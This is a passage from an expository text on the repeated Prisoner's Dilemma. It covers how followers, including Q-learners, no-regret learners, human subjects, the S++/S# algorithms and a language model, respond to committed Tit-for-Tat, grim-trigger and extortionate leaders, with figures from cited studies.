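It can also fail with only one round of memory if there are more than two actions. In another of their examples, both players choose a safe action that gives each a payoff of 0. If either deviates, the strategy then chooses randomly between two other actions. Matching its choice gives a payoff of 10 and mismatching gives −20, so a player who has to guess loses on average. A player who sees the choice first can match it every time.

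In both cases the punishment relied on unpredictability, so a leader that threatens to punish at random should publish its probabilities but keep the random draws secret. LaPorte and colleagues suggest that leader–follower stability is relevant to opponents that predict moves accurately, which may include large language models.

Players may not reach an equilibrium even when it survives. LaPorte and colleagues simulated a population of 50 players who imitated successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. Cooperation was highest when all moves were simultaneous, and it fell as rounds in which one player moved first became more common. Second movers usually learned to copy the first mover when such rounds were rare, but tended to defect whatever the first mover did when such rounds were frequent. These results come from one representative set of parameters, but they show that moving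 first doesn't by itself give a player a leader's influence.

### When both players try to lead

A leader often gains at the other player's expense. Gerstgrasser and Parkes trained agents to trade ammunition in a version of the video game *Space Invaders*, where each bullet was worth more to the buyer than to the seller. The price was just below the buyer's value when the seller led and just above the seller's value when the buyer led. In the 2026 version, the average price was 0.42 higher when the seller led, on a scale from 0 to 1.

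If both players commit without knowing what the other has done, neither is a follower and nobody adapts. Two friends who each commit to their own favourite restaurant eat alone and get 0. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the result depends on the rules they choose. The long-run averages below use an extortion factor of 3 and assume no errors, with the first player's payoff listed first:

| First player | Second player commits to Tit-for-Tat | Second player commits to extortion | Second player best-responds |
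|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to Tit-for-Tat | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Commits to extortion | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3.73, 1.91 |

Committing to extortion earns more than committing to Tit-for-Tat against a follower, but does worse against a player who has already committed to Tit-for-Tat. If the other player must be one of these two types, Tit-for-Tat is the better choice when there is more than about a 27% chance that the other player has committed to it.

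The order of commitment matters when the players can see it. A player who sees that the other is already bound to extortion does best to follow and get a payoff of 1.91, because an opposing commitment would leave it with 1. Each player therefore has an incentive to commit first and make sure the other knows.

If both players only pretend to be bound to extortion, they are in a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. A player loses 0.91 points by holding out for one more round, but gains an extra 1.82 points in every later round if the other gives in. At δ = 0.9, holding out is worthwhile if the other player has more than about a 6% chance of giving in during that round, so two unbound players could defect against each other for a long time.

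Two players committed to Tit-for-Tat avoid this contest, but their commitments prevent either from ending retaliation that starts by mistake. With a 1% error rate, they would average about 2.95 a round if both had committed to forgiving 20% of defections, instead of 2.25. A leader that might meet another leader therefore has a further reason to build some forgiveness into its rule before it commits.

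## Followers that learn by trial and error

A follower that knows it faces Tit-for-Tat can find its best reply by comparing three numbers, but one that doesn't know the leader's rule, or even the payoffs, can still try both moves and repeat whichever earns more. Whether it learns to cooperate this way depends on what it remembers and how it measures success.

### Q-learning against Tit-for-Tat

*Q-learning* is a common method of learning by trial and error. The learner keeps a table of estimates, one for each move in each state, where a state is whatever the learner remembers about the situation. The estimate Q(s, a) is the total discounted payoff it expects from making move a in state s and playing as well as it can afterwards. After each round, it updates the estimate for the move it has just made:

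new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + δ × highest estimate in the next state).

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one round's evidence moves the estimate. The learner usually makes the move with the higher estimate, but in a fraction ε of rounds it *explores* by choosing at random. Without exploring, it might never find out that a neglected move is better.

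Suppose the follower's state is its own last move, which determines its standing with a Tit-for-Tat leader. At δ = 0.9 the correct estimates are:

| Follower's last move | Cooperate now | Defect now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 | 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3 | 1.7 |

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that under general conditions Q-learning finds the best reply in an unchanging environment, which a committed leader provides. Even a follower that has settled into permanent defection can learn to cooperate. It values bad standing at 10, because it expects 1 point in every round, and good standing at 14, because it expects one payoff of 5 followed by 1s. An exploratory cooperation earns it 0 but restores its good standing, so the move is worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6. Because this is more than 10, the follower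 comes to prefer cooperation once it has tried it often enough.

This can take hundreds of rounds. If α and ε are both 0.1, the follower tries cooperation in only 5% of rounds, because half of its random choices are defections. Each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 12.6. Starting from zero, the estimate passes 10 after about 15 tries, or about 300 rounds.

A follower that is already cooperating also learns slowly, because each update relies partly on the estimate it is correcting. Each round of cooperation removes only a fraction α(1 − δ) of the remaining error, which is 1% when α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. The last column below shows how many rounds of cooperation the follower needs, starting from zero with the same α, before its error is smaller than the difference between the two moves.

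| δ | Cooperate | Defect once, then return | Difference | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 14.6 | 0.4 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 29.3 | 0.7 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 299.03 | 0.97 | 5,700 |

The follower may rank the moves correctly sooner than this, since errors in the two estimates can cancel. But the table shows that although patience makes cooperation more clearly the best reply, it also makes the estimates slower to settle.

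Small differences are also easy to overturn. If the leader reverses 5% of its responses, the advantage of cooperating in good standing falls from 0.7 to 0.48. The unpredictable payoffs also make the follower's estimate for cooperation vary around its correct value with a standard deviation of about 0.46, so the follower will sometimes conclude that defection is better and defect until its estimates recover. Deliberate forgiveness shrinks the advantage even more. If the leader forgives 20% of defections, cooperation is still the best reply at δ = 0.9, but only by 0.16 points, so a generous leader is harder to learn from than a strict one.

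### What the follower has to remember

Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested Q-learners with δ = 0.9 and α = ε = 0.1. They designed two leaders that can play any two-player game. *Bully* makes the same move in every round, choosing the one that has the highest payoff once the follower has adapted to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bully always defects. *Godfather* chooses a pair of moves that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. It plays its half of the pair and punishes the follower after any round in which the follower doesn't play the other half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Godfather is Tit-for-Tat.

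They used two followers. Q0 has a single state, so it remembers nothing about earlier rounds, while Q1 remembers its own last move. Each pair played 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs from the last 5,000 over 100 runs. The table gives the average payoff to the player named at the top of each column:

| Follower | Bully | Godfather | Q0 | Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q0 | 1.202 | 1.383 | 1.179 | 1.156 |
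| Q1 | 1.198 | 2.947 | 1.169 | 1.204 |

Only Godfather and Q1 achieved mutual cooperation. A simple formula shows how completely Q1 learned to cooperate. If a follower cooperates at random in a fraction x of rounds, a Tit-for-Tat leader cooperates equally often, and each averages

3x² + 5x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 3x − x².

A follower that cooperates except when it explores has x = 0.95, which gives 2.9475. This matches the observed 2.947, and the standard deviation across runs was only 0.004, so Q1 evidently learned the best reply every time.

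Q0 mostly defected, although it had the same discount factor. It has only one state, so "the highest estimate in the next state" is the same whichever move it makes and cancels when Q0 compares the two moves. Only the immediate payoffs are left, so Q0 chooses as if δ were 0. The leader's punishment lowers Q0's payoff a round late, so it reduces the estimate for whatever move Q0 is making by then, even if Q0 has just gone back to cooperating.

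Godfather still earned more from Q0 than the 1.15 it would have got from a follower that defected except when exploring, and the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.324. In the game of Chicken, where Q0 cooperated with Godfather much more, Littman and Stone observed a cycle that repeated every few dozen rounds. The learner cooperated for a while, then explored defection, which earned it more at first, and returned to cooperation after the leader had punished it for some time. Something similar may explain Q0's occasional cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

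Q0 can have trouble cooperating even when there is no temptation to defect. In the Assurance game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 instead of 5, so cooperating is the best response to cooperation even in a single round. Godfather still averaged only 1.387 with Q0, compared with 2.805 with Q1. The players could get stuck in mutual defection, and Q0 could not learn that cooperating for one round would make Godfather cooperate again.

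Success also depends on which move the follower remembers. Suppose it remembers only the leader's last move. Its current move affects the leader's next move, but the state it sees next round will be the leader's move in *this* round, which the leader has already chosen. That state is the same whether the follower cooperates or defects, so ordinary Q-learning again compares only immediate payoffs. Q1 succeeds because the single move it remembers is its own.

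In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained a variety of Q-learners against Tit-for-Tat. The learners differed in how much history they received, how they explored, and whether they stored their estimates in a table or in a recurrent neural network, which can in principle retain information from any earlier round. All of them learned to play optimally against Tit-for-Tat. They had more trouble against other learners, where the most successful ones had longer histories, used tables and explored for longer.

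Some rats can also learn to cooperate with Tit-for-Tat. In *High mutual cooperation rates in rats learning reciprocal altruism*, twelve rats chose between two levers, one to cooperate and one to defect, against an opponent programmed to play Tit-for-Tat. A rat earned one food pellet if both players cooperated and two if it alone defected. It had to wait four seconds if both defected and eight if it alone cooperated. Eight of the twelve rats met the researchers' criterion for learning to cooperate, which was cooperating in more than 60% of trials for five sessions in a row. These eight took about 30 sessions on average to learn, and then cooperated in 86% of trials.

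A learner that keeps changing partners has a harder problem, because the player that responds to its current move may not be its current partner. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 deep Q-learners, which use a neural network instead of a table. Each played against randomly chosen neighbours in a network and saw only its current partner's last move. In random networks where each possible link existed with a probability above 0.2, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Learners cooperated more in sparser networks, where each had fewer partners.

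In a second experiment, Son and colleagues let the learners choose their partners. When learners saw only one past move, telling them who each partner was reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. Defectors could then single out unconditional cooperators and avoid partners that retaliated. When learners saw five or ten past moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

### Why low regret means defection

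Many learning methods are designed to keep regret low, where regret is calculated by taking the opponent's moves as given. With a *no-regret* method, regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a follower that uses such a method must defect in almost every round.

Suppose the follower cooperates in K of the first N rounds. In each of those rounds, defecting against the same leader move would have earned it 5 points instead of 3 if the leader cooperated, or 1 instead of 0 if the leader defected. Each cooperative round therefore adds at least 1 point to the follower's regret, so its total regret is at least K. If regret divided by N goes to zero, K/N must also go to zero. For example, a method that keeps its regret below 3√N cooperates in fewer than 300 of the first 10,000 rounds.

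If the follower cooperates in at most K of N rounds, a Tit-for-Tat leader cooperates in at most K + 1. The follower gets at most 5 in each round where the leader cooperates and at most 1 in every other round, so its total is no more than N + 4(K + 1). As K/N goes to zero, its average payoff per round falls to 1, compared with the 3 it would have averaged by always cooperating.

The bound on K doesn't depend on the leader's rule. A no-regret follower will hardly ever cooperate with grim trigger or an extortionate leader either, and no leader can average more than about 1 against it in a long game. Littman and Stone point out that a player may sometimes gain by convincing a leader that it cannot recognise the effects of its actions, and so is not worth threatening. This can help in Chicken, but it is a poor defence against extortion here, because giving in to an extortion factor of 3 would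 still bring the follower 1.91 a round.

### Counting the leader's reaction

*Policy regret* corrects this by comparing the follower's total with what it would have earned by using the alternative from the start, with the leader reacting to it. Over 100 rounds against Tit-for-Tat, the two measures rank the follower's options in opposite ways:

| Follower's play | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
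|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that in some settings any sequence of play that does well on one of the two measures must do badly on the other. They also show that a wide class of algorithms can do well on both, provided the opponent uses an algorithm from the same class. But Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, say that this result requires opponents whose strategies become insensitive to recent history. Tit-for-Tat responds only to the last round, so it falls outside the class.

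A follower can measure the leader's reaction by playing the same way for several rounds. De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, built a method on this idea. The learner has a list of strategies, or "experts", and follows one for a whole phase before choosing again. An expert's first phase lasts one round, its second lasts two, and so on. The learner usually picks the expert with the best record, but in the i-th phase it picks at random with probability 1/i. It rates each expert only on what it earned while the learner was following it.

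Suppose the two experts are "always cooperate" and "always defect", and the leader plays Tit-for-Tat. The comparison is least favourable to cooperation when the cooperating expert takes over just after a defection and the defecting expert just after a cooperation:

| Length of phase | Always cooperate averages | Always defect averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
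| 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

If a phase lasts only one round, the defecting expert gets the gain from defecting, and the punishment falls in the next expert's phase. When phases last four or more rounds, the cooperating expert has the higher average payoff even in this worst case. De Farias and Megiddo prove that, in the long run, the method's average payoff is at least that of the best expert, which is 3 against Tit-for-Tat.

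Neither expert remembers anything, so a follower doesn't strictly need to remember the last move. Another follower without memory cooperates with probability x and gradually adjusts x to raise its payoff. Suppose it measures its average payoff against Tit-for-Tat over a long enough period to include the leader's reactions. That average is 1 + 3x − x², and its slope, 3 − 2x, is positive for every x up to 1, so the follower ends up always cooperating. If it instead assumes the leader won't react to its moves, defection always looks better, and it ends up always defecting.

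These methods work only if the leader gives the follower a second chance. De Farias and Megiddo assume a *flexible* opponent, meaning that the long-run average payoff from following an expert doesn't depend on earlier play. Tit-for-Tat is flexible with respect to both experts, but grim trigger isn't, because after one defection the cooperating expert gets 0 in every round.

Without an assumption of this kind, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) gives an example in which the learner cannot tell in advance which of two partners it faces. The best it can do is choose at random, which earns 1.5 on average, while the right choice would earn 2.

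Liu and colleagues extend policy regret to comparisons with strategies that respond to history and change over time. By this measure, two Tit-for-Tat players have low regret, although their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can guarantee low regret of this kind only if the comparison strategies change slowly and both they and the opponent are limited in how differently they can react to different histories. One of their learning methods works against opponents that have a fixed-length memory, change slowly and always give each move some minimum probability. A committed Tit-for-Tat leader that makes occasional random errors meets all three requirements.

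Powers and Shoham took a more direct approach with a learner called Manipulator. It counts how often the opponent makes each move after every possible history of the last k rounds, and uses these counts to work out the best cycle of moves in reply. If the opponent's memory is no longer than k rounds, Manipulator gets as close as desired to the best reply, after a training period that grows exponentially with k. Tit-for-Tat needs only k = 1, so it is one of the quickest rules to learn.

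### When exploration stops

A Q-learner with the right memory can still end up defecting if it stops exploring too early. Suppose Q1 starts with all its estimates at zero, never explores and happens to defect first. It gets 5 and falls into bad standing. If it then defects again, it gets 1, which raises its estimate for defecting in bad standing above zero. Its estimate for cooperating there stays at zero because it never tries it, so it defects for ever without having learned how the leader responds. If Q1 happens to cooperate first, it never tries defection and cooperates for ever, again without having learned how the leader responds.

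Optimistic starting estimates can replace exploration at first. If every estimate starts at 50, more than any plan could earn at δ = 0.9, each move does worse than its estimate when the follower tries it. The follower then switches to the other move, so it tests both in each standing.

A follower that keeps exploring occasionally triggers punishment. Against Tit-for-Tat, exploration lowered Q1's payoff by only about 0.05 points a round. Against grim trigger, a follower that cooperates but explores at the same rate would set off permanent punishment after about 20 rounds on average. Tit-for-Tat is therefore a much better leader for a follower that has to learn by experiment.

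Many simulations of price-setting learning algorithms let exploration fade to zero. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, report the criticism that this drives the cooperation in these studies, and that the apparent punishments may be artefacts of the learning process. They also argue that algorithms in real markets probably need to keep exploring, because demand and competitors change. How fast exploration fades also affects how long learners take to cooperate. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), in which two Q-learners play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with different rates of decay, observes that an agent might spend many lifetimes in prison before it learns to cooperate.

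### When the leader is learning too

All the successful followers above faced a leader that never changed its rule. A *naive learner* treats the other player's policy as fixed when it updates its own. This assumption is true against a committed leader but false when the leader also learns.

A Tit-for-Tat leader that starts to learn will end the cooperation it has established. Suppose the players take turns to learn, each finding its best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed. A patient follower that explores learns to cooperate in every state, including after the leader has defected. The leader then learns that the follower will cooperate whatever it does, so it defects in every round. When the follower's turn comes again, it learns to defect too.

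Meylahn and Janssen (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, checked all 256 pairs of deterministic strategies to find those that neither learner would leave. Their learners see both players' last moves and hold their strategies fixed for a long batch of rounds before both update at once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only stable pairs are those in which both players always defect, both use grim trigger, or both use win-stay, lose-shift. No stable pair includes Tit-for-Tat, so two learners of this kind will not settle on it.

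Meylahn and Schäfer asked how much time such learners spend cooperating if they never stop exploring. A stable pair of strategies is then only temporary, because random events eventually reverse the order of two estimates. They measured the stability of each pair by the smallest difference between the better and worse move in any state, and worked out when win-stay, lose-shift is more stable than permanent defection. When exploration is rare, the condition is approximately

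δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side of the condition is 1.5, so defection should dominate however patient the learners are. If mutual cooperation paid 4 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 2/3, or about 0.85 at an exploration rate of 0.1. Meylahn and Schäfer tested the condition in simulations of 200 million rounds over thousands of combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, and it strongly predicted whether cooperation or defection dominated. Grim trigger almost never appeared.

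Other studies also find that cooperation between two learners is precarious. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 with learners that have no memory, and finds that cooperation is only transient. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2023) proves that a learner with one round of memory can reach cooperation when it plays against a copy of itself. Cooperation depends much less on circumstances when a leader commits to Tit-for-Tat, because a patient follower with suitable memory and enough exploration then only has to learn to cooperate.

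The leader may not need to commit fully if it learns much more slowly than the follower. Wolfe and Plotkin studied *gradient learners*, which repeatedly make small changes to their strategies in whichever direction raises their payoffs fastest. Each learner cooperates with probability p after its opponent cooperates and with probability q after its opponent defects. Their equations imply that a follower that starts by always defecting against a fixed Tit-for-Tat leader will raise q first. The leader is nearly always defecting at that point, so q affects the follower's payoff most, and p becomes important only once the leader cooperates some of the time.

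Wolfe and Plotkin then simulated populations of 2,500 gradient learners, in which every learner played all the others and all updated at once. When all learned at the same rate, the population ended in universal defection. When learning rates varied widely around the same average, it ended close to generous Tit-for-Tat. In both cases forgiveness collapsed first, and the outcome then depended on how many learners still reliably returned cooperation. With varied rates, the slow learners had hardly changed by then, so those that began with a high p still had one, and their reciprocity made cooperation profitable for the rest.

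A persistent leader can also do better than one that learns well. Manipulator can lead with a more generous version of Godfather and switch to other strategies if its opponent doesn't respond. In Powers and Shoham's tests against a range of learning and fixed opponents, Manipulator earned more than Godfather in most types of game, but Godfather earned more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Powers and Shoham attribute this to the fact that Godfather sends a clearer signal, because it never explores, and waits longer for its opponent to adapt. The same persistence hurt Godfather in games where a player needs to adapt to the other's choice.

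## How people and language models respond to a fixed Tit-for-Tat player

A learning algorithm's response to Tit-for-Tat follows from its update rule and memory. People bring expectations about the opponent and ideas about fairness, and language models have been trained on a lot of text about the game. Researchers can study people and language models as followers by assigning the leader's role to a program that always plays Tit-for-Tat.

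### People who have to discover the rule

People cooperate more with Tit-for-Tat than with players who defect, but much less than the best reply requires. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, participants played ten rounds with each of 20 programmed partners, some playing Tit-for-Tat and the others defecting. Participants cooperated with the Tit-for-Tat partners 58.0% of the time when 80% of all partners played Tit-for-Tat, and 48.5% of the time when only 20% did. The Tit-for-Tat programs were the same in both cases, so how people treated one partner apparently depended on what they had come to expect from the others.

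Some followers don't realise that their moves affect what the leader does next. *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* compared games against a person with games against a computer that played Tit-for-Tat on 80% of trials. People cooperated less with the computer. In interviews afterwards, some said they had thought they could influence a human partner but not the computer, which they believed moved at random. They were wrong about the computer, but defecting is the sensible reply to a player who moves at random.

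Pool and Grofman, in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, asked whether people notice how reliably a leader copies them. Their subjects were 41 West Germans aged 15 to 21, who each played three games of 100 rounds and knew that the opponent was a computer. The payoffs were 8, 5, 0 and −3 pfennigs. In some games the computer copied the subject's last move with probability 5/8, in others with probability 7/8, and otherwise it made the opposite move. At these payoffs, a follower that doesn't discount should always cooperate if the probability is above 11/16 and always defect if it is below. (With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the dividing line would be 4/5, which is the 20% limit on reversed responses for a fully patient follower.)

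Before some games, subjects also read a message from a "spy", who reported that the computer kept to one strategy and that this strategy might depend on the subject's own moves. The cooperation rates, leaving out the first and last rounds, were:

| | Computer copies 5/8 of the time | Computer copies 7/8 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply | Always defect | Always cooperate |
| Cooperation without the hint | 25.2% | 42.8% |
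| Cooperation with the hint | 36.5% | 55.3% |

Thirty-five of the 41 subjects cooperated more when the computer copied their moves more reliably. Between the first game and the second, cooperation rose from 31.5% to 47.6% among subjects whose opponent became more reliable, and fell from 42.2% to 25.8% among the others.

The hint raised cooperation in both conditions, including the one where cooperating lost money. Pool and Grofman had expected it to bring people closer to the best reply in both. Followers who learn that the leader reciprocates may conclude that they should cooperate, without working out whether this leader reciprocates often enough to make cooperation the best reply.

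### People who know the rule

To remove doubt about the leader's strategy, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told people that their opponent was a robot playing grim trigger, made them pass a quiz on what that meant, and showed them the robot's next move before every choice. The payoffs were 120, 75, 30 and 15 points, equivalent to 5, 3, 1 and ⅓. People also knew the chance of another round, which served as the discount factor δ. The best reply is to cooperate throughout when δ is above 1/2 and defect throughout when it is below.

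They chose grim trigger because it makes mistakes easy to identify. Cooperating after a defection always loses points against grim trigger, but it can be the right move against Tit-for-Tat. A Tit-for-Tat robot would also have raised the threshold to 0.75, above every δ that the first two groups faced.

Each person played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ:

| Group | First-round cooperation at δ = 0.1 | First-round cooperation at the highest δ | Made the best move in every round |
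|---|---|---|---|
| 100 students | 10% | 76% (δ = 0.7) | 2% |
| 149 online workers | 26% | 74% (δ = 0.7) | 1% |
| 101 students, longer games | 15% | 78% (δ = 0.85) | 3% |

People cooperate more when the game is expected to last longer, and this effect is stronger when they know the leader's rule. Using estimates from earlier experiments, Duffy and colleagues calculate that cooperation between two inexperienced human players would rise only from 45.5% to 56% as δ goes from 0.1 to 0.7. Theory predicts that cooperation jumps from 0% to 100% at δ = 1/2, but they found that it rose gradually. At δ = 0.4, more than half of the people in the first two groups cooperated in the first round, although defecting earns more.

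People also made two other kinds of error in later rounds. More than half of each group cooperated at least once after triggering the robot's permanent defection, when cooperating could only lose them points. Between about 70% and 80% of each group cooperated for a while and then defected at least once. Duffy and colleagues interpret much of this switching as a gamble that the current round would be the last. The gamble makes no sense at a constant δ, because the expected future is the same in every round, yet people in the first two groups took it more often as they gained experience.

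Partial knowledge of the leader's rule can also increase cooperation. Duffy and colleagues note that in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, cooperation rose with the stated probability that the opponent was a Tit-for-Tat robot.

### Extortionate and generous programs

The researchers in these experiments did not design their programs to take more than an equal share from a cooperative follower. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested some programs built to do so. They paired 60 German biology students with one of four programs for 60 rounds, and told the students neither how long the game would last nor that the opponent was a program. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing, a tenth of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. On the usual scale, the programs averaged:

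| Program | Earns in the long run if the follower always cooperates | Earned from the students |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (factor 3) | 3.73 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion (factor 1.5) | 3.31 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | 3 | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 2.37 |

The extortionate programs outscored the students they played, as the theory guarantees, but they earned less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

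Against strong extortion, each 10 percentage points of cooperation that a student withheld lowered the program's score by about 0.29 points a round and the student's by about 0.11. Students in that condition averaged about 1.28 points a round, when always cooperating would have earned them about 1.91.

The students cooperated less against strong extortion than against strong generosity, and the size of the monetary incentive doesn't explain the difference. Switching from permanent defection to permanent cooperation gains a follower 0.91 points a round against strong extortion and only 0.77 against strong generosity. The students may have been punishing the program, or they may have failed to work out its rule in 60 rounds. More than half of all the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary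 instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, analysed data from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiment and likewise found that selfish learning, in which a player changes strategy only to raise its own payoff, could not explain people's behaviour when payoff and fairness conflicted.

Cooperation is also harder to start with an extortionate program. After mutual defection, the strong generous program cooperates again 36% of the time, but an extortionate one never does, so the follower has to cooperate first and receive a payoff of 0 for that round. The students reciprocated strongly, cooperating in 81.1% of rounds after the program had cooperated and 22.0% otherwise. When each player waits for the other to cooperate, mutual defection can last a long time even without any intent to punish.

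*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* helps to separate these explanations. The researchers used the two strong programs again, with 256 students in eight groups of 32. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether the students knew their opponent was a computer. When students didn't know, generosity earned more in both games and its lead was larger in the longer one, so more time to learn was not enough to put extortion ahead. When students knew, the two programs earned about the same in the short game.

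Extortion scored higher only when students knew they were playing a computer and had 500 rounds, by 2.94 points a round to 2.26. Students then cooperated with the extortionate program 56% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 76% in the last 100. In the final 60 rounds the program averaged 3.13 points, slightly more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. A plausible reason is that a machine won't relent, as a person might. Students still took hundreds of rounds to find that cooperating earned them more points.

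Neither experiment included Tit-for-Tat. The strong generous program is a much more lenient leader because it bears three quarters of whatever the two players lose by not cooperating fully, whereas Tit-for-Tat and its opponent split that loss about equally. Tit-for-Tat might therefore have earned more than 2.26 from the same students.

People who extort other people meet the same resistance. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, partners of human extortioners often defected even though this lowered their own earnings. The extortioners didn't give way. They earned less than generous players did in games without a bonus, but only before the researchers added a €10 bonus for competitive success to the extortioners' earnings. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation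 payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where extortionate strategies were part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion caused cooperation to break down.

A difference in power can change this. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports that when one player in each group had more power, the stronger players who used it to extort earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. The extorters' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1, but cooperated no less.

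### An algorithm that can lead or follow

The designer of a program that must play many partners can't know in advance whether the program should lead. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with Machines*, studied an algorithm called S++ that makes this choice during play. It uses the payoff table to compute a set of "experts", each a complete strategy. Some are leader-like and are designed to push the partner towards a chosen outcome, which may be fair or favour S++. Others are follower-like, including a simple learner that looks for the best reply to the partner's play.

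S++ also keeps an *aspiration level*, the average payoff it treats as achievable, and considers only experts that could reach it. It follows one of these for m rounds and then updates:

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff over the m rounds,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the aspiration starts at 4, λᵐ is 0.9, and S++ tries to exploit a partner who answers with constant defection, which leaves S++ with 1 point a round. The aspiration falls to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97. It is now below 3, so experts that aim for mutual cooperation become eligible.

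In simulations of Chicken, S++ first tried to bully a copy of itself, then switched to fair cooperation when this failed. Against Bully, the fixed leader that Littman and Stone had also used, it learned to accept being bullied. Against one kind of learner, it kept up the pressure until the learner gave in.

Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across 144 types of two-player game and found that S++ performed best overall. On average payoff, Bully ranked third in games of 100 rounds and first in games of 50,000, while Godfather, a generalised form of generous Tit-for-Tat, fell from 11th to 22nd. Most of those games are not Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bully simply defects, and Crandall and colleagues say generalised Tit-for-Tat does well. The ranking is therefore better evidence that one fixed rule doesn't suit every game than of how Tit-for-Tat performs in the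 Prisoner's Dilemma.

S++ didn't reliably establish cooperation with people, although it did so about as often as people did with each other. Crandall and colleagues therefore added *cheap talk*, non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The extended algorithm, S#, picks from 19 stock messages to propose plans, threaten or explain itself, and favours experts that fit the partner's latest proposal. In the last of three studies, 66 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and a turn-taking game with each other or with S#, without knowing which. Messages doubled the proportion of mutual cooperation between two people and between a person and S#. S# sent more threats and less praise than people did.

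In theory a selfish leader's announcement should have no influence, so the size of this effect is striking. It probably helped that S# usually did what it said it would, since it generated its messages from the plan it was following. By contrast, a sizable share of people broke promises, and many defected after several rounds of mutual cooperation, which almost always lowered their own earnings. Pairs of S# players cooperated more than pairs of people, and Crandall and colleagues estimate that the difference would nearly have vanished if the people had kept their promises and continued to cooperate once cooperation was established.

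### Language models

S# predates the widespread use of large language models and needed a fixed menu of messages. A current language model can read a description of the game and give reasons for its moves, but its training text contains a lot about Tit-for-Tat. A model that cooperates with a reciprocating opponent may have inferred the opponent's rule, or it may be repeating standard advice. Researchers need opponents or conditions for which the standard advice is wrong to distinguish these explanations.

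*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model from 2025, against five fixed opponents, including Tit-for-Tat, grim trigger and an unconditional cooperator. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers measured how likely the model considered the opponent to be an unconditional cooperator and how likely the model was to defect. In one game shown in the paper, the model became much more likely to defect in round 14, after it had correctly identified the opponent as an unconditional cooperator. The best reply to such an opponent is to defect in every round, so this looks like adaptation to the opponent's rule, but one game from one model is weak evidence.

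A player must test its opponent before it can infer that the opponent is harmless. The tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) include a Bayesian program that keeps a probability for each of four rules: Tit-for-Tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect. The program can't distinguish the first three until it defects. A language model that has never defected has no better basis for the inference.

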